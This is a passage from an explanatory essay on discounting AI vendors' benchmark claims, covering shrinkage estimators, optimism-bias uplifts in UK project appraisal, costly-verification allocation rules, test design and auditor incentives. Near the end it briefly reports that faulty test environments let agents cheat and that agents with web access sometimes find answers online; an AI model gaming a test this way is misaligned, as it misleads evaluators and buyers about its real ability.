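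Two consultations are also too few to tell good scribes from bad ones. If all 20 were equally good and each invented something in 26% of consultations, about nine of them would do so at least once in two, so the results are compatible with no difference in quality. They may also be out of date, since the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that they apply to tools in use through summer 2025 and that such tools change quickly.

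### When the setting changed and nobody overstated

A task gap can be large even when the vendor's figure is accurate and the vendor has promised nothing more. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to review fixes that AI agents had written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the fixes had passed the benchmark's automatic checks. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions.

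A vendor that reports 60% on this benchmark is accurately giving the share of repairs that pass the checks, but a company that reads the figure as the share of faults it can stop worrying about is applying it to a different setting. METR notes that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would, so the gap may shrink in normal use. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

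If reviewers rejected half of the repairs counted in each vendor's score, scores of 80% and 70% would fall to 40% and 35%. The ranking would stay the same, but the better system's lead would shrink from 10 points to 5, which matters if that system costs more.

A buyer can often separate the two problems by testing a product twice, once on the vendor's kind of task and once on the buyer's own. If the first test reproduces the vendor's figure, any drop in the second comes from the change of task. CAISI did this for DeepSeek. The sepsis study came close by recalculating its result with different timing.

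### Why published failures exaggerate the usual gap

People are most likely to hear about the cases with the largest gaps. Regulators pursue claims that look false, journalists report surprising failures, and researchers have more reason to test a product that users already complain about. Averaging the published failures therefore overstates the typical gap, much as choosing the system with the highest reported score leads a buyer to overestimate its performance.

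The gaps that attract attention can be much larger than the average gap. Suppose vendors' figures exceed independent ones by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and only gaps above 10 points attract attention. About 8% of products would have gaps that large, and their average gap would be 12 points, four times the average across all products.

Some large gaps also stay hidden. Vendors of finished products control who can test them, and the Stanford team could not at first get access to Westlaw's tool. Hospitals and law firms that discover a problem have little reason to publish it. This missing evidence biases the published record the other way, toward smaller gaps, but nobody knows by how much.

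Comparisons that include products regardless of how they performed are a better guide to the usual gap. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison, which used one model per developer, comes fairly close to this and found differences of about one point. Ontario's tests covered every approved vendor and found errors in all of their products, but they didn't include vendors' figures for comparison. For finished products, no comparable sample yet pairs vendors' claims with independent results, so buyers know that gaps of 13 to 45 points occur, but not how often.

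## How large a discount should a buyer apply?

A buyer can discount vendors' scores in two ways. A uniform discount subtracts the same number of points from every score, to remove the inflation that vendors share. Shrinkage pulls each score toward the average of its group, and pulls less reliable scores further. A uniform discount affects whether to buy and how much to pay, but only shrinkage can change which system looks best.

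### What a uniform discount changes

In the opening example, five vendors reported scores of 81, 79, 78, 74 and 70. The common shift was 6 points and the average overstatement was another 2, so the company should take 8 points off every score. Vendor A's 81 becomes 73 and vendor B's 79 becomes 71.

If automation pays for itself only at 75% or more, the company should now buy nothing. If a lower score would do, the discount still affects how much the company should pay, though it leaves A's 2-point lead over B unchanged. Suppose the company's current tool fixes 60% of faults, and each additional point is worth $5,000 a year. The company should then pay at most $65,000 a year for A, rather than the $105,000 that A's reported score would justify.

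The discount applies only to inflated scores. If the company tested its current tool on the company's own faults, the 60% needs no discount.

### The shrinkage rule

After the uniform discount, the scores are right on average, but the top one probably still contains more than its share of luck and overstatement. Suppose a discounted score is d points above the average true quality of the group. The buyer has to decide what share of d, called k, to credit to the system. If quality and error are independent, the average squared mistake is:

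**(1 − k)² × quality variance + k² × error variance**

The first term is the real quality that the buyer ignores, and the second is the error that the buyer mistakes for quality. Setting the derivative to zero gives the k that makes the total smallest:

**k = quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)**

The shrinkage rule is then:

**estimated quality = group mean + k × (reported score − common shift − group mean)**

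The error variance is the variance of overstatement plus that of sampling noise, so k is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, as in the earlier split of the winner's lead. With the standard deviations used there (3 points for quality, 2 for overstatement and 1 for noise), k is 9/14, or 0.64. Here is the rule applied to the five vendors, whose discounted scores average 68.4:

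| Vendor | Reported score | After uniform discount | After shrinkage | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 73 | 71.4 | 66 |
| B | 79 | 71 | 70.1 | 72 |
| C | 78 | 70 | 69.4 | 71 |
| D | 74 | 66 | 66.9 | 69 |
| E | 70 | 62 | 64.3 | 63 |

The order stays the same because k is positive and the same for every vendor, so the difference between any two estimates is k times the difference between the scores. The company would still buy from A, and A would still fall short of the company's expectations, but by 5.4 points instead of 15.

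Shrinking all scores by the same proportion can still change which system is the better buy when prices differ. A's lead over B falls from 2 points to 1.3, so that lead is worth about $6,400 a year instead of $10,000. If A's system costs $8,000 a year more than B's, the company should now buy from B.

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use the same rule at Meta to estimate the effects of product changes that did well in experiments. They show that if the assumptions about the group are right, the estimate needs no further correction for picking the winner. This doesn't hold when somebody tests one thing repeatedly and keeps only the good results, as a vendor does when it publishes the best of 27 runs. The buyer has to allow for that separately, as part of that vendor's overstatement.

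### When the second-best score should win

Shrinkage can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. In a new example with two vendors, the group mean is 82, quality varies by 3 points and the common shift is zero. Vendor A reports 90 from its own set-up, and the buyer thinks such figures have a typical error of 5 points. Vendor B reports 88 from an outside tester's run, with a typical error of 1 point.

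| Vendor | Reported score | Error | k | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 9 / (9 + 25) = 0.26 | 82 + 0.26 × 8 = 84.1 |
| B | 88 | 1 | 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90 | 82 + 0.90 × 6 = 87.4 |

B wins by 3.3 points. If quality and error follow bell curves, there is an 88% chance that B's system really is better. Even if A's system scored a perfect 100 in A's own set-up, its estimate would be only 86.8.

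A would win if its typical error were below 2.1 points, if quality varied by more than 8.4 points, or if the group mean were above 87.2, with the other inputs unchanged in each case.

B's error of 1 point is also optimistic, because a system that has already seen the test's tasks keeps that advantage when an outsider runs the test. If this adds an error of 4 points, B's total error is about 4.1 points and its estimate drops to 84.1. If A's 5 points already included that error, the two systems would be tied.

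### Where the inputs come from

Most of the inputs come from comparisons like those in earlier sections.

| Input | How to estimate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Common shift | Average gap between vendors' scores and results on the buyer's kind of task | 1.1 points for seven developers on GPQA Diamond (same questions, so no task gap) |
| Spread of overstatement | Standard deviation of those gaps, after removing noise | About 1 point on GPQA Diamond, about 4 on disguised coding tasks |
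| Sampling noise | Number of tasks | 4.3 points for 113 tasks, 2.0 for 500, at a score of 70% |
| Quality variance | Variance of the scores minus the error variance | See below |

The spread in the first example reflects differences in set-up, and the spread in the second reflects differences in familiarity, so a buyer whose vendors differ in both ways should add the two variances.

A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on Smith and Winkler's remedy, contains a puzzle for trying out the last row. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each has an estimate printed on it. One estimate, 50, is exact. The other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. These nine estimates have a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5. That leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes, so k is 5/71.5, or 0.07. The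 nine estimates average 48.6, so the rule values the "60" box at 49.4 coins, less than the 50 in the exact box. The exact box was the right choice, since the other nine each held 45 coins.

With only a few vendors, this subtraction is unreliable. The five scores in the opening example have a variance of 19.3. Subtracting an error variance of 5 leaves 14.3 for quality, so k would be 0.74. But a variance calculated from five values is very uncertain, so the 95% range for k runs from about 0.28 to 0.97. The buyer would do better to estimate the spread from a larger group, such as all comparable systems on a public leaderboard.

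A vendor's record can also justify a discount of its own. Suppose its last few products fell short of their reported scores by more than rivals' products did. Some of that excess is probably chance, so the buyer should shrink it too:

**expected extra overstatement = average past excess × v / (v + w/n)**

The buyer should multiply a vendor's average past excess by v/(v + w/n) and subtract the result from the vendor's next score. Here v is the variance in lasting overstatement between vendors, w is the variance in one vendor's gap from product to product, and n is the number of past products. If the standard deviations are 2 and 3 points, then v is 4 and w is 9. For a vendor whose past excess averages 6 points, the buyer should then subtract 3.4 points if there are three past products, but only 1.8 if there is one. This discount can change the buyer's choice because it differs between vendors.

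### When shrinking makes the estimate worse

The rule assumes that overstatement is unrelated to quality. If the two have a correlation of r, the best k becomes:

**k = (σq² + rσqσb) / σ²**

This is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from reported scores. When weaker systems overstate more, r is negative and the slope can rise above 1. If it does, the buyer should widen the reported differences instead of shrinking them.

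On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 image test, the slope was 1.69. PyramidNet led ResNet-110 by 4.9 points on the original test and by 10.3 on the new images. A buyer using a k of 0.64 would have shrunk the original lead to 3.1 points and might have refused to pay extra for a much better model. On ImageNet, the corrected slope was close to 1, which is a reason not to shrink the differences between models' scores.

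These slopes may not apply to products on sale, so a buyer with enough pairs of vendor scores and independent results should measure the slope directly.

### What happened when the UK adjusted its cost estimates

The British government has used similar discounts on its own projects for more than 20 years. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to correct for "optimism bias" by raising estimates of cost and time and lowering estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the correction on their organization's average past forecasting errors.

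Officials without such records can use the standard figures in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. The starting uplift for construction or purchase costs is 24% for an ordinary building, 66% for unusual civil engineering and 200% for equipment and software development. Officials can reduce the uplift as they deal with the usual causes of overruns, but somebody independent should verify their precautions first. In the guide's example, a specialist hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million starts with an uplift of 51%, or £151 million in total. Precautions such as hiring only contractors who have built similar projects cut the uplift to 39%. The estimate falls to roughly £140 million, including about £0.9 million for the precautions.

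An AI buyer could likewise start with the average gap for similar products and reduce it only for evidence the buyer can check, such as a rerun in the buyer's own test harness.

Within each type of project, the starting uplift is a uniform discount. It raises every cost estimate by the same percentage, so the cheapest option stays cheapest, but it can change the choice between types. According to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017), the professional body for British actuaries argued that such large allowances distort comparisons between projects.

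Overruns after the policy began were much smaller. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) covers 39 large UK transport projects approved after 2003, which cost 5% more than estimated on average, compared with 38% in a study of 50 earlier public projects. The government had aimed for budgets that would be enough half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. In the United States, where planners did not use these uplifts, budgets were supposed to be enough 70% of the time, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within them. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* also reports that estimates for British rail projects were reasonably accurate once they included uplifts and contingencies, with an average increase of 7%.

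The before-and-after comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Some of the earlier projects were not transport projects. Park also measured overruns from the approval of construction, after most of the planning, whereas HM Treasury's standard uplifts reflect overruns measured from an earlier stage. In the Swedish data described earlier, most of the cost increase came before the decision to build, so this later starting point could explain much of the drop from 38% to 5%.

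Even if the uplifts caused all of the improvement, they corrected only the average. Park's projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. An expert panel wrote in the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* that optimism-bias estimates are "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". That criticism is fair when an official has to choose between two roads, but too harsh when a finance ministry needs a realistic total across projects.

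Discounts can also go out of date. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) compared the transport department's uplifts with new data from about 7,000 projects. For early-stage computing projects, the official uplift was 200%, but the average overrun was 69%. For roads close to final approval, the official uplift was 3% and the measured overrun was 22%, partly because officials often applied the uplift to estimates that already allowed for risk. De Reyck and colleagues also recommend using the mean overrun instead of the median, because a few very large overruns raise the expected cost. A buyer of AI systems should likewise use the mean gap between reported and actual results when a few vendors greatly overstate theirs.

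### Which group does a vendor belong to?

The most obvious objection to shrinkage is that the result depends on which group the buyer chooses. In the two-vendor example, vendor A could argue that it belongs with the leading developers, whose systems average 88 rather than 82. If the buyer used that group for both vendors, A's estimate would be 88.5 and B's 88.0, and A would win.

Forecasters of public projects face the same difficulty. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on forecasting from the record of similar projects and found results that were positive overall but mixed. A broad group contains projects that are too different, while a narrow one contains too few to give a reliable average. Some researchers address this by starting with the group's record and updating it with evidence about the particular project, as the shrinkage rule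 does. In simulated decisions, Bordley (2014) found that this combination had smaller errors than either source alone.

A buyer can also try several plausible groups and see whether the choice changes. If it does, the scores do not settle the matter.

Mudd and colleagues offer a more formal remedy, called hybrid shrinkage. It gives each item its own multiplier, λ, on the assumed variance of quality:

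**k = λ × quality variance / (λ × quality variance + error variance)**

A score far from the group mean is evidence that the assumed spread is too narrow for that system, so the method raises λ and shrinks the score less. Suppose quality and error both have a standard deviation of 3 points, so that the ordinary k is 0.5. With both of the method's tuning constants set to 4, a system 3 points above the mean keeps 1.2 of those points, compared with 1.5 under ordinary shrinkage. A system 15 points above the mean keeps 10.7, compared with 7.5.

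In simulations, ordinary shrinkage worked best when the assumptions about the group were right, and hybrid shrinkage held up better when they were wrong. Mudd and colleagues also compared estimates from 167 real experiments with the results of repeating them. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. These experiments were a company's tests of its own product changes, so they show that shrinkage corrects well for noise, but not whether it would correct for vendors who overstate their results.

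Another approach does not require assuming a group. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024), cited by Mudd and colleagues, corrects the winner's estimate by modeling how the winner was selected. The correction is large when the winner barely beat its rivals and shrinks as the margin grows. This helps a buyer estimate how well the winner will perform, but it gives no reason to choose a different system. It also corrects only for noise, not for a test set-up that favors the vendor's system.

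### Does shrinkage punish an honest outlier?

A vendor with an exceptionally good system and an accurate score will get less credit than it deserves. If its system is 6 points better than average and k is 0.64, the buyer will credit it with only 3.9 of those points on average. The rule is not right on average for systems of a given quality, but it is for systems with a given score, which is more useful to the buyer because the buyer knows only the score.

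A discount does limited damage to a vendor when all scores are equally reliable, because the vendor keeps its rank and loses only part of the premium it could charge. A vendor whose score is less reliable than others can lose the sale, but it can then ask an outside party to run the test. If vendor A scored 90 again in a run as reliable as B's, its estimate would rise from 84.1 to 89.2, and it would beat B.

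Applying a discount can also hurt the buyer. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study by Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022) that examined how raising cost estimates would have affected 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The higher estimates would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, and the portfolio as a whole would have been no better.

Hybrid shrinkage protects dishonest outliers as well as honest ones, because it treats an extreme score as a sign of unusual quality when it could equally be a sign of unusual overstatement. If 1 vendor in 20 overstates by 20 points and the rest report honestly, the earlier score of 15 points above the mean is 93% likely to come from an overstater. The best estimate of that system's quality is then 1.8 points below average, not 10.7 above. A buyer cannot tell from the score alone which assumption is right,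 and so should not use hybrid shrinkage on vendors' own figures without some evidence that large overstatements are rare.

### New vendors

A new vendor has no record of gaps between its reported and actual results, so the buyer is less sure how much it overstates and will shrink its score more. Shrinkage pulls scores toward the group mean, lowering those above it and raising those below it. This seems unfair to a new vendor that has a high score and has done nothing wrong, but a new vendor with a below-average score will look better than a known vendor with the same score.

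The choice of group can do more harm. Suppose a buyer groups a start-up with other start-ups, whose mean is 76, instead of with all vendors, whose mean is 82. With a k of 0.64, this lowers the start-up's estimate by 2.1 points whatever it scores. The buyer should group start-ups separately only if independent results show that their systems are worse, and should stop doing so once there is enough evidence about the vendor itself.

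Even when the estimates are fair, a buyer who always picks the highest one may never try an unfamiliar system, and so never learn whether its score was accurate. In the two-vendor example, Vendor A has a 12% chance of being better than B despite its lower estimate. Another comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests examining the most promising options most closely before choosing, then penalizing any remaining uncertainty. On that advice, A's score of 90 would be a reason to test its system but not yet to buy it.

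## When is an independent test worth paying for, and how should it be run?

Discounting makes better use of information the buyer already has. Testing the systems on the buyer's own tasks adds new information but costs money, so the buyer needs some idea of how much they would gain from a test.

In the earlier model with five vendors, quality varies by 3 points, overstatement by 2 and noise by 1. Picking the system with the highest reported score gains an average of 2.80 points of quality over a random pick, and always picking the best system would gain 3.49. Testing these five systems can therefore improve the choice by at most 0.69 points on average.

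### What a test adds

A buyer who tests all five systems should combine the results with the reported scores, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate. The remaining uncertainty about each system's quality is then:

**1 / remaining variance = 1 / quality variance + 1 / error variance of reported score + 1 / error variance of test**

**quality gained = expected maximum × √(quality variance − remaining variance)**

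If the test has a standard error of 2 points, the first line is 1/9 + 1/5 + 1/4, or 0.561, so the remaining variance is 1.78. The buyer gains 1.163 × √7.22, or 3.12 points. The table assumes that the systems solve about 80% of tasks and that their test errors are independent. In its last column, a point of quality is worth $5,000 a year, as in the previous section, and the buyer keeps the system for three years.

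| Standard error of test | Tasks per system | Quality gained | Improvement from testing | Value over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 2.80 | | |
| 4 | 100 | 2.92 | 0.13 | $1,900 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.12 | 0.33 | $4,900 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 3.34 | 0.54 | $8,100 |
| Perfect knowledge | | 3.49 | 0.69 | $10,400 |

The reported scores are still useful after a test. A buyer who relied only on the 400-task test would gain 2.90 points, hardly more than from using the reported scores alone, which are free.

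The value of an independent test depends mainly on how much overstatement varies between vendors. With the same 400 tasks, the improvement is only 0.03 points if all vendors overstate equally, but 0.94 points if the standard deviation of overstatement is 4 points. Independent testing is therefore most useful when vendors choose their own harnesses or may have trained on the tests they report. It is nearly useless for choosing between systems that an outsider has already compared fairly on similar work.

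A test can be worth far more when the buyer is also deciding whether to buy at all. In the opening example, vendor A reported 81, its true quality was 66, and automation paid for itself only at 75 or above. At $5,000 a point per year, buying A's system would lose $45,000 a year. Testing A alone on 100 of the company's own tasks would give a result below 75 about 97% of the time. Such a test also measures the common shift, which a comparison of vendors' scores does not.

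### What a test costs

Running the systems is often cheap. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars for a leading model, or very roughly $1 a task. One pass through a related benchmark with images cost over $2,200 for the most expensive model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of about $800 for running one agent through eight benchmarks, with costs on one of them ranging from $0.08 to $32 a task. Robotics tasks can cost more. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives an average of $27 for each attempt by GPT-6 Astra at one such test.

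The buyer's own tasks also take time to prepare and check. Suppose this costs $50 a task and each attempt costs $1. Testing five systems on the same 400 tasks would cost $20,000 for preparation and $2,000 for the attempts. The total of $22,000 is well above the $4,900 that the test is worth in the table. The test would pay for itself if a point of quality were worth about $22,000 a year or more, as it might be to a larger company.

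Some buyers can use published independent results instead of paying for their own test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that rising costs have made independent testing too expensive for academic groups and encouraged private firms such as Artificial Analysis to take it over. Another firm, Vals AI, tests models on both public and private tasks. These firms' results can remove the effects of vendors' harnesses and selective reporting, but a buyer with unusual work still wouldn't know how much results on its own tasks would differ.

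### Which systems to test

A buyer can use the reported scores to choose which systems to test. In the five-vendor model, testing only the top two, with a standard error of 2 points, provides about 80% of the gain from testing all five. This saves three-fifths of the cost of running the systems but none of the cost of preparing the tasks, so shortlisting matters most when attempts are expensive. At $27 an attempt, running 400 tasks would cost about $54,000 for five systems and $22,000 for two.

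Vendors with large overstatements could fill the shortlist. In the earlier case, 1 vendor in 20 overstates by 20 points. Among 20 vendors, at least two will do so 26% of the time, and they will then almost always take both places on a shortlist of two. At least five will do so only about 0.3% of the time, so a shortlist of five is much safer. A buyer who finds that every system on the shortlist does badly should go back and test others.

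Testing one system at a time makes this easier. Martin Weitzman's 1979 rule for searching among uncertain options gives each untested system a critical value t:

**t = E[max(q, t)] − cost of test**

Here E means the average over the values the buyer thinks q might take. Each system has its own t, the quality at which the expected gain from testing that system equals the cost of the test if the best system tested so far has that quality. The buyer starts with the system that has the highest t and stops when the best tested quality exceeds the t of every untested system.

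In the opening example, the shrunken estimates were 71.4 for A, 70.1 for B and 69.4 for C. Suppose a test reveals true quality and costs $1,500, equivalent to 0.1 points over three years. With the variances used here, t is about 2.2 points above each estimate. The company tests A first and finds a quality of 66, which is below B's t of 72.3, so it tests B next. B's quality is 72, which is above C's t of 71.6, so the company stops testing and buys B. A noisier test would lower each t, because the buyer would learn less from it.

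### When vendors know the rule

Weitzman's rule takes the reported scores as given. But a vendor that knows it needs a high score to get tested has a reason to exaggerate. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out the best rule when every claimant wants to win, knows its own value to the person choosing, and can be checked at a cost. The model has no payments between the chooser and the claimants, so it fits a buyer who has already fixed the price.

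The best rule names one favored claimant and a threshold:

1. Subtract the cost of checking each claimant from the value it claims.
2. If nobody except the favored claimant is above the threshold, choose the favored claimant without checking anyone.
3. Otherwise, check the claimant with the highest result, which may be the favored one. Choose it if its claim proves true, and choose someone else if not.

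Vendors gain nothing by lying, because an ordinary vendor can win only after its claim is checked, and the favored vendor's own claim doesn't affect whether it wins unchecked. That happens only when the other vendors' claims are low.

To find the threshold, the buyer solves this equation for t and subtracts the cost of a check:

**E(q) = E[max(q, t)] − cost of check**

This equation differs from Weitzman's only on the left side, because the buyer can choose the favored claimant without testing it and get its average quality, E(q). The favored claimant should be the one with the highest threshold.

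Suppose three vendors' systems are each equally likely to have any quality between 60 and 80, and a check costs the equivalent of 2.5 points of quality. Then t is 70 and the threshold is 67.5, so a rival must claim more than 70 to trigger a check. Neither rival does so 25% of the time, and the favored vendor then wins without a check. If a check costs only 0.4 points, t falls to 64 and the favored vendor wins without a check 4% of the time.

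Other things being equal, the favored claimant should be the one with the higher expected quality, the less uncertain quality or the higher cost of checking. For many buyers that would be the current supplier, whose quality they already know fairly well. They would stay with it unless a rival claimed enough of an improvement to justify a test. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that favoring claimants with a higher cost of checking gives them a reason to make themselves expensive to check.

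The model's assumptions fit AI only roughly. A vendor may not know how well its system will do on a particular buyer's tasks, and tests are noisy. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the rule remains nearly optimal when checks are slightly noisy, but moderate noise complicates matters. The model also assumes that the buyer knows how likely each level of quality is. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this assumption.

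The best rule changes again if the buyer can check only the winner, after the choice, and can impose only a limited penalty. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) find in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* that, when there are many claimants, the buyer should shortlist everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then choose from the shortlist at random. If the buyer always chose the highest claim, claimants would be too tempted to exaggerate.

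### How to run the test

1. **Collect tasks from the buyer's own recent work and keep them unpublished.** They should come from many projects or departments, because related tasks tell the buyer less than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.
2. **Decide in advance how large a lead would justify the choice.** If one system costs more or would be disruptive to install, a lead of half a point may not be enough.
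3. **Use one harness for every model, preferably the one the buyer will use.** Epoch AI notes that a standard harness is usually enough for comparing models, while measuring the best they can do requires leading commercial products. A buyer choosing between finished products should test each with its own harness, since that is part of what the vendor sells.
4. **Test the version that the vendor will deliver.** This includes the effort setting, safety filters and connection to the model. Turning down a model's randomness to get steadier results is a mistake unless the buyer will also use it that way. In one of Miller's examples, doing so triples the part of the variance that repeated runs cannot remove.
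5. **Give every system the same tasks, and run each task several times.**
6. **Record the cost of each attempt.** In a robotics test described in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded 98.8% of the time at about $12 a task, and Opus 5.5 99.2% of the time at $18. Many buyers would prefer the cheaper model. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for research agents, calculates costs from a fixed list of prices so that later price changes do not distort comparisons.
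7. **Score the winner on a second set of tasks if its exact quality matters.** The test has a winner's curse of its own. If the buyer picks the highest of five test scores, each with an independent standard error of 2 points, the winner's will be about 1.3 points too high on average.

A second set is not always worth paying for. With 100 tasks, its result would be right on average but have a standard error of 4 points, much larger than the 1.3-point bias it removes. A buyer who only wants a reasonable estimate can shrink the first result instead. A second set is more useful when the buyer will base a price or staffing decision on the score and can afford several hundred tasks.

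### Why shared tasks save so much

When two systems attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores and so affects the difference between them less. For each task, the variance of the difference between systems A and B is:

**variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B**

At a success rate of 80%, each system's result on a single task has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If two systems are tested on separate tasks, the covariance is zero, so the difference between their results has a variance of 0.32. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, when both models do the same tasks, the variance of the difference is usually about the same as that of one model alone, which here would be 0.16 instead of 0.32.

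Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a gap between two systems 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none:

**tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / gap²**

Repeated runs reduce the variance further by averaging out luck in single attempts. On a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the choice of problems accounted for less than a fifth of the variance of the difference, and variation between runs accounted for the rest. If the share is exactly a fifth, four runs per task reduce the variance from 0.16 to 0.032 + 0.128/4, or 0.064. The table shows what a buyer would need to detect a gap of 3 points.

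| Design | Tasks to prepare | Attempts by each system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, one run | 5,600 | 2,800 |
| Shared tasks, one run | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Shared tasks, four runs | 560 | 2,200 |

Testing every system on the same tasks halves the number of attempts and cuts the number of tasks to prepare by three-quarters, since the buyer no longer needs a separate set for each system. Running each task several times then reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the number of attempts, which saves money when tasks are expensive to prepare and attempts are cheap.

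A buyer who has to choose a system does not need this much certainty, because the system with the higher estimate is still the better bet even if the gap isn't statistically significant. The test that improved the choice by 0.33 points needed 400 tasks with independent errors, but it needs only about 200 if all the systems attempt the same tasks, or 80 if each system attempts them four times. At the prices assumed above, the 80-task design cuts the cost of testing five systems from $22,000 to $5,600, which is close to the $4,900 the test was worth to the smaller company.

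The saving applies only to choosing between systems. With 80 tasks, each system's own score would still have a standard error of almost 4 points, because the buyer may happen to pick tasks that are easier or harder for all the systems. A buyer who also wants to know whether a system exceeds 75% needs more tasks.

A buyer may also be able to stop a test early. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks to see how soon a partial run showed which of two agents had the higher final score. A partial run was good enough if it was wrong at most 5% of the time in either direction, included every group of tasks in about the right proportion and left no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided. This took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, a test of using apps, and 25% on the customer-service test tau-bench, but 90% on SWE-bench Verified.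 On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, even 95% was not enough. Requiring a lead of 5 or 10 points, rather than any lead, allowed earlier stopping there. The fraction needed varies by test, so a buyer who tests in stages should set the required lead beforehand and include every kind of work in each stage.

### Where independent tests go wrong

Testers often underestimate the uncertainty in their results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that typical methods of testing language models produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a buyer believes a test's standard error is 2 points when it is actually 4, the test improves the choice by at most 0.13 points instead of 0.33, and the buyer will give the result too much weight.

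Comparing many systems also produces false alarms. Five systems make ten pairs, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns against simply testing every pair. If all five are equally good and the buyer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each pair, at least one pair will appear to differ about 29% of the time.

Tests can also be faulty. Epoch AI reports that errors in the computer environment can let agents cheat or make tasks impossible, and that agents with web access sometimes find the test's answers online. Because of technical difficulties, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested two of its models. Before comparing systems, a buyer should check that a correct solution passes each task and an empty one fails.

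Independent testers can also disagree about what they should be measuring. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had safety filters that screened requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering. Depending on how a tester connected to the model, a flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or got no answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes four ways of dealing with this:

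| Tester | What it did | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of the product | First on its index, with 64.9 |
| Vals AI | Published scores with Opus 4.8's answers and with refusals counted as failures | 75.1% or 74.9% overall, but 93.2% or 55.6% on GPQA Diamond |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated tasks that Fable 5 had done alone from the rest | 22.8% alone, 22.0% overall |
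| ARC Prize | Did not run its verified tests, because Anthropic would keep the questions for 30 days | None |

On GPQA Diamond, the science test, Fable 5 ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests and 94th when those requests were refused. Both results are valid, and a company should use the one that matches how its own flagged requests are handled. However, few companies need a model mainly for difficult science questions, and the overall index hardly changed between the two methods. Buyers would settle the matter by running their own test with their usual mix of requests and their usual way of connecting to the model.

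ARC Prize's decision points to a risk for buyers too, because running a private test usually means sending its questions to the vendor's servers. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service often has weaker data protection than outside hosts, although it may be the most reliable place to run the model. This risk matters little for a single purchase, because the vendor has no time to train on the questions. A buyer who plans to reuse the questions should find out how long the vendor keeps them and what it may do with them, and should replace some each time.

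### Who should pay the tester?

A vendor can hire an outside tester too, but the tester may then hope to be hired again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system, and the researchers randomly assigned the others to a new one with four changes:

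- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the cost of an average audit. Plants under the old system paid about $480, often less than the measurements cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received $1,050 an audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

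Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported airborne dust just below the limit at 73% of plants, but repeat measurements found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems in the same period reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

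The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the incentive helped, but they did not randomize its timing. Randomly assigning auditors probably matters too, since a plant that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one even if somebody else pays.

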